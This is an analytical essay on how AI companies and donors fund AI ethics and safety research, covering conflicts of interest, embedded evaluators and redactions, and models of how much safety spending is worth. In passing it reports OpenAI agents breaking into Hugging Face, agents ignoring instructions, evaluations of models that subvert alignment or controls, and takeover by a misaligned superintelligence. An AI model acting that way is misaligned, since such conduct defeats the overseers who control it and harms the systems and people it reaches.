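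They counted someone as working on AI ethics if the person had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 33 such people whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from the companies. When they included past jobs, internships and support during doctoral study, the figure rose to 32 (97%).

Another 16 people had published too little about their funding to be classified. Depending on how many of them had ties, the true share is between 39% and 71% for direct funding, and between 65% and 98% for ties of any kind. An internship 15 years ago also counts as much toward the 97% as a large current grant.

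The 58% for ethicists matches the share of all AI faculty in the sample with known funding who had received company money (48 of 83). Companies were evidently funding AI researchers in general, and there is no sign in these figures that they singled out ethicists. This weakens any suggestion of a campaign to buy off critics, though the money could still do harm.

Companies also had links to the places where researchers debate these subjects. Of 17 commentaries on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with a financial tie. At NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at one of the companies. The exception, a workshop on financial services, featured four heads of AI from big banks.

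Abdalla and Abdalla measured researchers' ties to companies but did not check whether those with ties reached different conclusions. They say they cannot prove that companies meant to influence anyone. They argue that researchers who need grants will adapt their questions to suit their funders, often without noticing.

### What the tobacco industry bought

Their paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco company's covert search for friendly scientists. The comparison is useful because lawsuits later exposed the industry's internal documents. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study smoking and health. Its advisory board included distinguished scientists, and by 1986 it was advertising that it had provided more than $130 million in support and that this had led to nearly 2,600 published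 papers.

Much of the research the tobacco industry funded was good. But most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking, such as the basic science of cancer. The people who controlled the money, often lawyers, rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous and looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The industry could then show juries a long list of universities it had supported.

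The council could get what it wanted by choosing which subjects to fund, without any scientist falsifying a result. Nobody has comparable internal records from AI companies' grant programmes, and Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the analogy is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Another difference, at least as important, is that tobacco companies wanted to avoid finding out that cigarettes killed people, whereas an AI company usually needs to know if its agent ignores instructions.

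### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Finding out whether money changes results requires many studies of similar questions with different sponsors, which medicine has. The best measurement is a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which pooled evidence from 75 papers on drug and device studies. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. If 60 of every 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

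The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks, so sloppy methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can influence results in subtler ways, even if each published trial is honest. It can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a dose or an outcome that suits it, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety test that a developer commissions on its own model. The developer could pick a test with easy attacks, or compare its safeguards with those of an old model. Other company-funded work is much less open to this kind of bias. A mathematical proof is right or wrong whoever paid for it, so the 27% figure would be a poor guide to the theoretical projects AISI funds.

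No comparable measurement for AI appears to exist. Researchers could make one by having several teams test the same model on the same budget, with the developer paying only some of them. A consistent gap between the two groups would be much better evidence that funding shapes results than a count of researchers who have taken grants.

### Influence on subjects and influence on findings

There is fairly strong evidence that company money affects what researchers study. A company that writes or co-writes a call for proposals decides what is eligible, and researchers who need money apply for the grants available. Tobacco industry funding is an extreme example.

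Evidence that company funding alters findings is much thinner in AI, and the clearest example concerns employees rather than grantees. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Researchers working on certain topics also had to consult policy and public relations staff. A company can enforce such rules more easily on its employees than on its grantees.

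There are counterexamples in both groups. SecureBio published its virology results although they were awkward for the AI Safety Fund's donors. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors all work for Microsoft Research, reviewed half a decade of studies and concluded that practitioners still lack training and consistent support from their organisations. However, employees can more easily criticise an industry than a product their employer is about to launch. Published papers are also a biased sample, because they exclude any paper that a company stopped.

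The two kinds of influence can combine. Suppose companies fund a hundred honest studies of how to make a hiring system fairer, and nobody funds a study of whether employers should use such systems. Even if every study is sound, someone who reviews the literature will find plenty of evidence that hiring systems can be improved and almost none that they should be scrapped.

Funders with other priorities can correct a lopsided choice of subjects, but publication rules can't, because they don't get neglected studies done. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities should stop competing with companies at the frontier and concentrate on judging and reproducing research. That would help most with doubtful findings, but academics can't reproduce work on a model that its owner keeps private.

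### Safety groups that live on AI wealth

Philanthropy is an alternative to company money, but more and more of it also comes from AI wealth. Alexander Berger, who runs the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, expects that wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. The figure comes from a model and covers giving to all causes, and nobody has committed to giving it. Anthropic has since listed, but OpenAI has not.

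Some outside scrutiny of AI companies already depends on a few large donors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its budget will rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

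If a serious accident caused AI shares to collapse, donors who hold them would have less to give just when investigators had the most to do. A nonprofit that relies on these donors also has a conflict of interest, though a less direct one than with a company grant, because a report that delayed a profitable model could reduce the fortune of the person who pays for its next report. Many of the new donors will be founders and employees of the companies under scrutiny, so an evaluator could end up testing its own donors' work.

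The conflict is easy to exaggerate. Someone who joined Anthropic because they worried about catastrophe may be more eager than most donors to fund harsh criticism of the company. Donors can also reduce both problems by selling shares early and giving the proceeds as multi-year grants or endowments, since a group that already has five years of funding has little reason to watch the stock market.

Existing rules on independence mostly don't cover donations from a company's shareholders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator could meet both conditions while depending on donations from Anthropic's shareholders.

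### What evaluators inside companies may publish

Access can make an evaluator dependent on a company even without payment, because an evaluator that loses its access can no longer do its job. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six evaluators at Anthropic use the company's equipment, office space and internal tools, and the company can redact their reports.

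METR had reviewed confidential material from the company before this arrangement. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on material that readers could not see.

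The redactions mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is central to Christiano's fear of a runaway feedback loop. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

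Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety argument, because a faster race would leave everyone less time for precautions. But a company protecting trade secrets would want the same redactions, and readers cannot tell how much each reason contributed. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they must trust METR's interpretation of it, which is a lot to ask because METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

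*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The essay appeared a month before METR's staff moved in. It quotes METR's admission that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

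The point about authority is the most serious, because changing the staff would not fix it. Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably end the arrangement. The point about social ties is also fair, but METR's conduct since then counts somewhat in its favour. METR opened its report by saying that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, which an evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would not have done.

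OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. In November the company named four groups to work inside it: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements in which each group works within a set scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocol also covers conflicts of interest and disputes.

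NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he approves of the four choices and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

Two of the four groups have published details of their work. Transluce will send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo insisted on being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls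 "meta-transparency".

| Evaluator and company | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with internal tools | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models subvert alignment or control | Public reports, with the right to explain limits |
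| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |

Apollo has published research with OpenAI, and its grant for monitoring comes from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributed. Few organisations know enough about scheming to evaluate models for it, and most of those that do have probably collaborated with a large developer. A rule that excluded them all would leave OpenAI with evaluators who know less about scheming, so disclosing the ties is more practical.

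### Intermediaries, blind selection and publication rights

One safeguard that defenders of company funding can point to is an intermediary, such as a charity or a public agency, between the company and the researcher. A grantee then has less reason to fear that one donor will punish an unfavorable result, especially if several donors have pooled their money. But the intermediary's independence depends on the people who run it. The Council for Tobacco Research looked independent and had eminent advisers, although lawyers made many of its decisions. Donors can also still choose the research subject when they set up the fund, and the intermediary may itself depend on AI shares.

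Blind selection usually means that reviewers do not know who wrote a proposal. This reduces favouritism, though in a field as small as alignment an experienced reviewer can often guess the author. It does not stop a company from favouring projects that suit it. Blind selection can also mean keeping the company from seeing the proposals, as NSF did with Amazon, and this matters more for corporate funding.

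Evaluations need a different kind of separation, because the evaluator has to know which company it is testing. An outside body could assign evaluators to companies, so that no evaluator would have to please a company to be hired again. Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor.

Publication rights do the most to protect findings. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered in advance, which makes it harder for a sponsor to hide a failed trial or change what it was meant to measure. AI evaluators could similarly publish their test plans before they see a model and commit to reporting the results. Repeatable tests would also help, as Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued in EconoTimes' coverage of METR's new access. Other people could then check the first evaluator's results by running the same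 test on the released model.

Even if researchers have the right to publish, some findings will be redacted because they would help people build weapons or attack networks. But a company can give up the final say over what to cut. It could show the full report to a body with no stake in the outcome, such as a government institute, and let that body confirm publicly that each cut was necessary.

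## Whether this funding addresses existential risk

Most of the company programmes described so far pay for research on harms that people can already observe, and a few pay for research on loss of control. Critics agree that the balance is wrong, but they disagree about which kind of research gets too much money.

### Three arguments about priorities

According to the distraction argument, talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from harms that AI is causing now, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. The editors of *Nature* made this case in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes their view that narratives about existential risk "are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other examples. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told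 *El País* that the subject "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

Supporters of the opposing neglect argument think responsible AI programmes leave the gravest risk largely unfunded and give companies a good reputation that helps them develop AI faster. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, puts the shortfall at a factor of more than 1,000. The alignment nonprofit Resolution is more concerned about speed, and warns that developers are building superintelligence "very fast, using tighter feedback loops and more resources" than outside researchers have.

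Both camps suspect companies of using safety as cover. Swoboda and colleagues cite David Thorstad's argument that companies talk about existential risk to look safety-conscious and deflect attention from the harm they do today. Supporters of the neglect argument suspect the same of fairness grants and voluntary promises.

Others deny that the two kinds of work compete. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the existential-risk side, argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find that AI ethics and AI safety researchers already share some problems and methods, and argue that both groups would benefit from working on them together.

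### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read the headlines and first few lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

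The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not seem to distract people from immediate harms. Ratings for those harms rose by 0.18 points in February, and in June the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

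One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment found no such drop, so the May result was probably chance.

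The researchers do not seem to have been biased toward concern about existential risk, since Hoes announced the findings in a post that referred to "sci-fi doom". But the experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read five headlines. The study is good evidence about public concern and weak evidence about budgets, because people can worry about two problems at once, but a funder cannot spend the same dollar on both.

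Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, this is another reason to doubt that extinction crowds other subjects out of public attention.

### Whether it distracts governments and funders

Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument as philosophers, by writing out its premises. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

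- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

The argument also needs a further premise, that these effects distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt every step of this argument. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment in a year, to $25.2 billion. Executives were already prominent in policy debates because they had money and power. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one risk might increase attention to others.

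They concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms may prioritize removing biased or toxic material from training data, but this may be useless against a superintelligent system. A regulator with limited staff would have to choose between such work and work on existential risk.

The philosophers were not entirely neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Their examples also come mostly from American politics before 2025. A better example for the other side is the British AI institute, which dropped bias from its remit in 2025 but kept loss of control, though ministers justified the change more by security and economic growth than by the risk of extinction.

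The company programmes are a more direct test because they involve actual sums. The Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's Fast Grants together offered roughly $56 million for research on severe risks, including money from governments and philanthropists. Adding all $130 million of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, which also covers young people's development, brings the total to about $186 million. Anthropic's fund for economic research and the OpenAI Foundation's programmes for jobs and community groups come to $550 million, about three times that total.

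Companies have given little money to research on bias, and Amazon's pledge of up to $10 million is still among the largest. But they have given little to alignment too, so alignment funding cannot be the main reason bias research gets so little. The largest recent company programmes for outsiders are about jobs, which are partly a present concern and partly a forecast. A supporter of the distraction argument could fairly reply that public grants and researchers' careers matter more than company programmes, and nobody has measured how talk of extinction affects those.

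### Neglect of the gravest risk

The same figures give more support to the neglect argument. The Alignment Project and the Fast Grants were aimed at controlling very capable systems, but only one of the AI Safety Fund's 11 named grants is directly about misalignment, and the OpenAI Foundation has not said how much of its $130 million will go to model safety. None of the other large programmes addresses loss of control, which Christiano considers an urgent danger.

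Companies do much of their alignment research in-house, so it would be too strong to call this work unfunded. Humanity would most likely survive an engineered pandemic, but it might not survive an extreme one. Funding for work on biological misuse therefore also reduces existential risk somewhat, even if most of its value lies in preventing smaller disasters.

### Safety work as cover

The best-known evidence on whether safety work can serve as cover for capability work is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues. They combined the results of several general tests into a single capability score for each of dozens of language models, then compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could train a generally better model and present the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress on safety.

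The improvement can be real even when the correlation is close, since a model that understands questions better may well give fewer false answers. But a close correlation does suggest that funders should spend elsewhere, because commercial development would produce the same improvement without a grant. The models in the study are now several generations old, so the particular correlations may have changed.

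Concern about measurement has continued since those models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 163 papers that connect AI ethics and AI safety and found that about three-quarters discuss what evidence a safety claim needs. According to one paper they quote, many benchmarks do not define what they are supposed to measure. According to another, a probe meant to detect whether a model is being truthful might only detect whether a sentence contains a negation.

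Some of the funded projects are fairly safe from this problem. On SecureBio's virology test, a higher score means a model could give more help to someone making a virus, so no company can present a rising score as a safety improvement. The Stanford project on new training methods is more vulnerable to it, since those methods might also speed up training and improve models.

This half of the neglect argument is plausible but largely untested. *Safetywashing* shows that companies could mislead people in this way, but not that any of these funders did, or that a good reputation helped a company develop AI faster. Testing the effect of reputation would require evidence about what regulators, customers or recruits would have done if a company had never announced its safety programmes.

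### Shared methods in separate fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers to find out how much AI ethics and AI safety have in common. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much safety work never appears at a conference.

They found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study many of the same subjects, including how to explain a model's decisions, how to design meaningful tests, and what happens when a system receives data unlike its training data. The two fields also share tools such as autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to find bias in a model's internal representations, and safety researchers use them to find the concepts a model uses.

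Safety and ethics research overlap most in learning what people value. A safety researcher may ask how to reliably train a model on human preferences, while an ethics researcher asks whose preferences those are. The Alignment Project's study of people's honest preferences requires answers to both questions.

Yet AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an OpenAI model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the rest, 72 presented both fields' concerns without examining the tensions between them, 59 tried to connect the fields critically, and 32 mainly attacked the other field's assumptions. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be in the last group.

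The 95.4% figure probably overstates the separation. A paper on explaining a model's decisions counts as disengaged if it never discusses the other field, even if researchers in that field could use its method. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, but where their ratings differed from the model's, they read its explanations and sometimes changed their own ratings.

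Sharing methods does not guarantee that progress in one field helps the other, and safeguards can conflict. The study cites evidence that some ways of reducing toxic language make models less fair to marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. None of the 59 papers that connected the fields dealt with robustness against attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The connections are mostly about values and governance, while much of the work that companies fund is technical.

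The evidence that the fields share methods is therefore stronger than the evidence that they support each other. The researchers did not study funding, but suggest it may be a main cause of the hostility. Kasirzadeh works partly for Google DeepMind and had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which gave to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Neither tie obviously favours the result, but both illustrate how few researchers in this area have no link to a funder.

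### Sudden and gradual existential risk

Kasirzadeh has also argued, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, that present harms can become existential. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe caused by very capable AI, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up slowly as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each weaken institutions a little, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

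If only decisive risks count, few programmes address existential risk, and most of those are alignment and control research. If accumulative risks count too, research on mass unemployment or misinformation could also reduce existential risk, even though no funder describes it that way. Swoboda and colleagues define existential risk more narrowly as the risk of human extinction, which excludes a permanent political collapse that left people alive.

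A useful test under the accumulative view is whether a project studies either how harms reinforce one another or whether society could recover from them. A looser test would include almost any project, because almost every harm weakens something. The fairness awards from Amazon and NSF would rarely pass the stricter test, because they mostly funded studies of one kind of system at a time, such as the scores that juvenile courts use. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme comes closer in its stated aims, since accumulative harms would erode a society's ability to recover.

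### How much spending the risk would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins his estimate with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year. How much of that a society should spend depends on how well the spending works.

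In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They should keep moving money to risk reduction until another dollar spent there does no more good than a dollar of consumption. That gives the formula

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the probability of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

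Jones uses cautious values to illustrate the formula. He sets η at 0.01, which means that 1% more spending reduces the risk by only 0.01% of its current level. He sets δ at 1% and V at 180, because $10 million is about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. Their product is 0.018, so a society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

His full model allows for diminishing returns. In the main version, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People in this version are assumed to care only about their own lives, not about future generations. The table shows the best level of spending in this version and some others.

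| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Even in the model's main version, ten years of enormous spending removes only a third of the risk. The spending is still worthwhile because the model assigns a very high value to everyone's life.

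Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both. With the other main assumptions unchanged, an initial risk of 0.1% would be low enough to justify spending nothing.

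The estimate depends most on how much spending on alignment research reduces the chance of extinction, which Jones had to assume because nobody has measured it. His values for life are standard in American policy, and his 1% risk is below the median answer of 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in a large survey. A reader who thinks the research would do almost nothing can accept the rest of the model and still reject the spending.

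Shulman and Thornley similarly think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. Advocates of preventing them often appeal to longtermism, which gives great weight to the lives of future people. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments could not impose.

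### The pledges beside Jones's estimate

One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly one eight-thousandth of that. Even if Anthropic sold all the shares in its planned Public Benefit Fund at their first-day value of $87.5 billion and spent the money on existential risk within a year, that would be less than a third of the $290 billion.

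This comparison exaggerates the shortfall in research, because Jones's figure covers spending on anything that reduces the risk. It could include stockpiles of protective equipment, inspections of data centres, or income lost by developing AI more slowly. During the pandemic, most of the cost was lost economic activity. Alignment researchers could not usefully spend $290 billion next year, and Jones does not suggest that they should.

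The claim that AI safety is underfunded more than a thousandfold also leaves out in-house research. The company-linked programmes for severe risks and Resolution's grant together come to about $350 million, or roughly one eight-hundredth of a year's spending at 1% of GDP. Because that money is spread over several years, the gap in any one year is wider. Adding what AI companies spend on their own safety research could reduce the gap to a few hundredfold, which is still very large under Jones's assumptions.

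### The pledges beside company spending

AI companies' own budgets are a more practical comparison. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is about $137 million a day. The table shows how long OpenAI would take to spend each programme's value at that rate.

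| Funding | Sum | Main purpose | Time for OpenAI to spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's share of the fairness programme | Up to $10 million | Fairness | Under 2 hours |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Alignment of very capable systems | Under 2 hours |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Mostly misuse | About 2 hours |
| Alignment Project | About $36 million | Alignment and control | About 6 hours |
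| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | Over $130 million | Biology, cyberdefence, model safety, young people | About 23 hours |
| Grant to Resolution | Up to $160 million | Alignment | About 28 hours |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Jobs and the economy | About 35 hours |
| OpenAI Foundation's largest pledge | $25 billion | Diseases and AI resilience | 6 months |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $87.5 billion | Undecided in October 2026 | 21 months |

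The two largest sums are the least certain. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic has promised to give even 2% of its pledge to alignment research, but if either did, that would be at least $500 million, more than all the other programmes in the table for severe risks combined.

Anthropic's budget is growing just as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the company's share filing, which reports computing and infrastructure costs of $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

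Gan also cites the closest thing to a published figure for Anthropic's safety effort. In one week of 2026, about 6% of the company's research computing went to safety, according to Anthropic's best-effort labels. If research took half of the second quarter's spending, 6% of that half would be about $167 million, slightly more than Resolution's grant. That week may not be typical, and the company's definition of safety is probably broader than alignment. Yoshua Bengio and others have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

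### The $160 million grant to Resolution

The grant to Resolution is the largest in the table that is entirely for alignment, and it comes from a charitable funder, Coefficient Giving, rather than a company. Resolution is certain to get $108 million, and will get the other $52 million only if it hires enough good people and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited more than ten months for an announcement.

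Resolution wants stronger assurance that an AI system is aligned than today's tests can give, or evidence of why such assurance is hard to get. It will pay for researchers, AI models that help with mathematical theory, and small and medium-sized experiments, but does not plan large training runs. A small part of the grant is for alignment research at other organisations.

The grant partly addresses the neglect argument, because $160 million is a large sum for one research group. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and Resolution hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and people who became rich from Anthropic's share offering will bring much more money into the field.

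### Why more money may not buy as much safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how a company should divide its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. His model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from then on.

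With that division, people permanently lose control of AI in 75% of cases. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. The model is useful for comparing ways to use computing power, not for predicting the outcome.

More resources might improve safety less than expected, partly because of diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn about safety comes from systems already in use and needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% multiplies this half by about 1.4, so total learning rises by only a fifth. Nearly tripling the share, to 14.5%, raises learning by about 35% and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

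That large benefit depends on how productive safety research is. If it is only a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe starts at 97.9%, and the same increase in computing power reduces it to just 96.8%. Jones's model has the same weakness, because both economists must assume how well safety research works before they can calculate its value.

In Gan's model, computing power devoted to safety also reduces risk more when it comes early. If the company puts more than a third of its computing power into safety at the start and then gradually reduces the share, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51% instead of 58%, at about the same cost to customers, because early knowledge protects people for more of the dangerous period. Under its 2023 promise of computing power, OpenAI could supply most of the chips in the last year, which would be the least useful time in the model.

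The source of the computing power also matters. If a company takes it from capability research rather than from customers, that research slows, so dangerous systems arrive later and safety researchers have more time. In one of Gan's comparisons, computing power taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than the same amount taken from customers. An outside donor such as Coefficient Giving can pay for more alignment research, but it cannot provide this extra benefit because it cannot slow down OpenAI or Anthropic.

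Slowing capability research also makes customers wait longer for better models. Whether it is the better choice depends partly on how much of the company's computing power already goes to research. In Gan's main case, it is the better choice once research takes more than 64%, whatever happens to the freed computing power later. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety research there should take computing power from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

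Gan tested whether safety research backfires by making AI more capable, as supporters of the neglect argument might expect. When he let safety research speed up capability research, the chance of catastrophe rose only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%. The effect could be larger in reality, because Gan chose the strength of the speed-up himself. His result at least suggests that safety research can be worth funding even if some of it helps companies build stronger models.

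The model doesn't account for the limited supply of researchers. Resolution plans to pay well above the usual nonprofit salary, so some of its money may only move researchers from one group to another. AI models that do alignment research could ease this shortage, which is one reason Resolution is investing in them. But they would need more computing power, and would compete for it with customers and capability research.

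Governments could require companies to reserve a share of their computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum, but the White House accord does not set one. A minimum would be difficult to enforce because auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and Gan notes that companies do not yet keep the records auditors would need.
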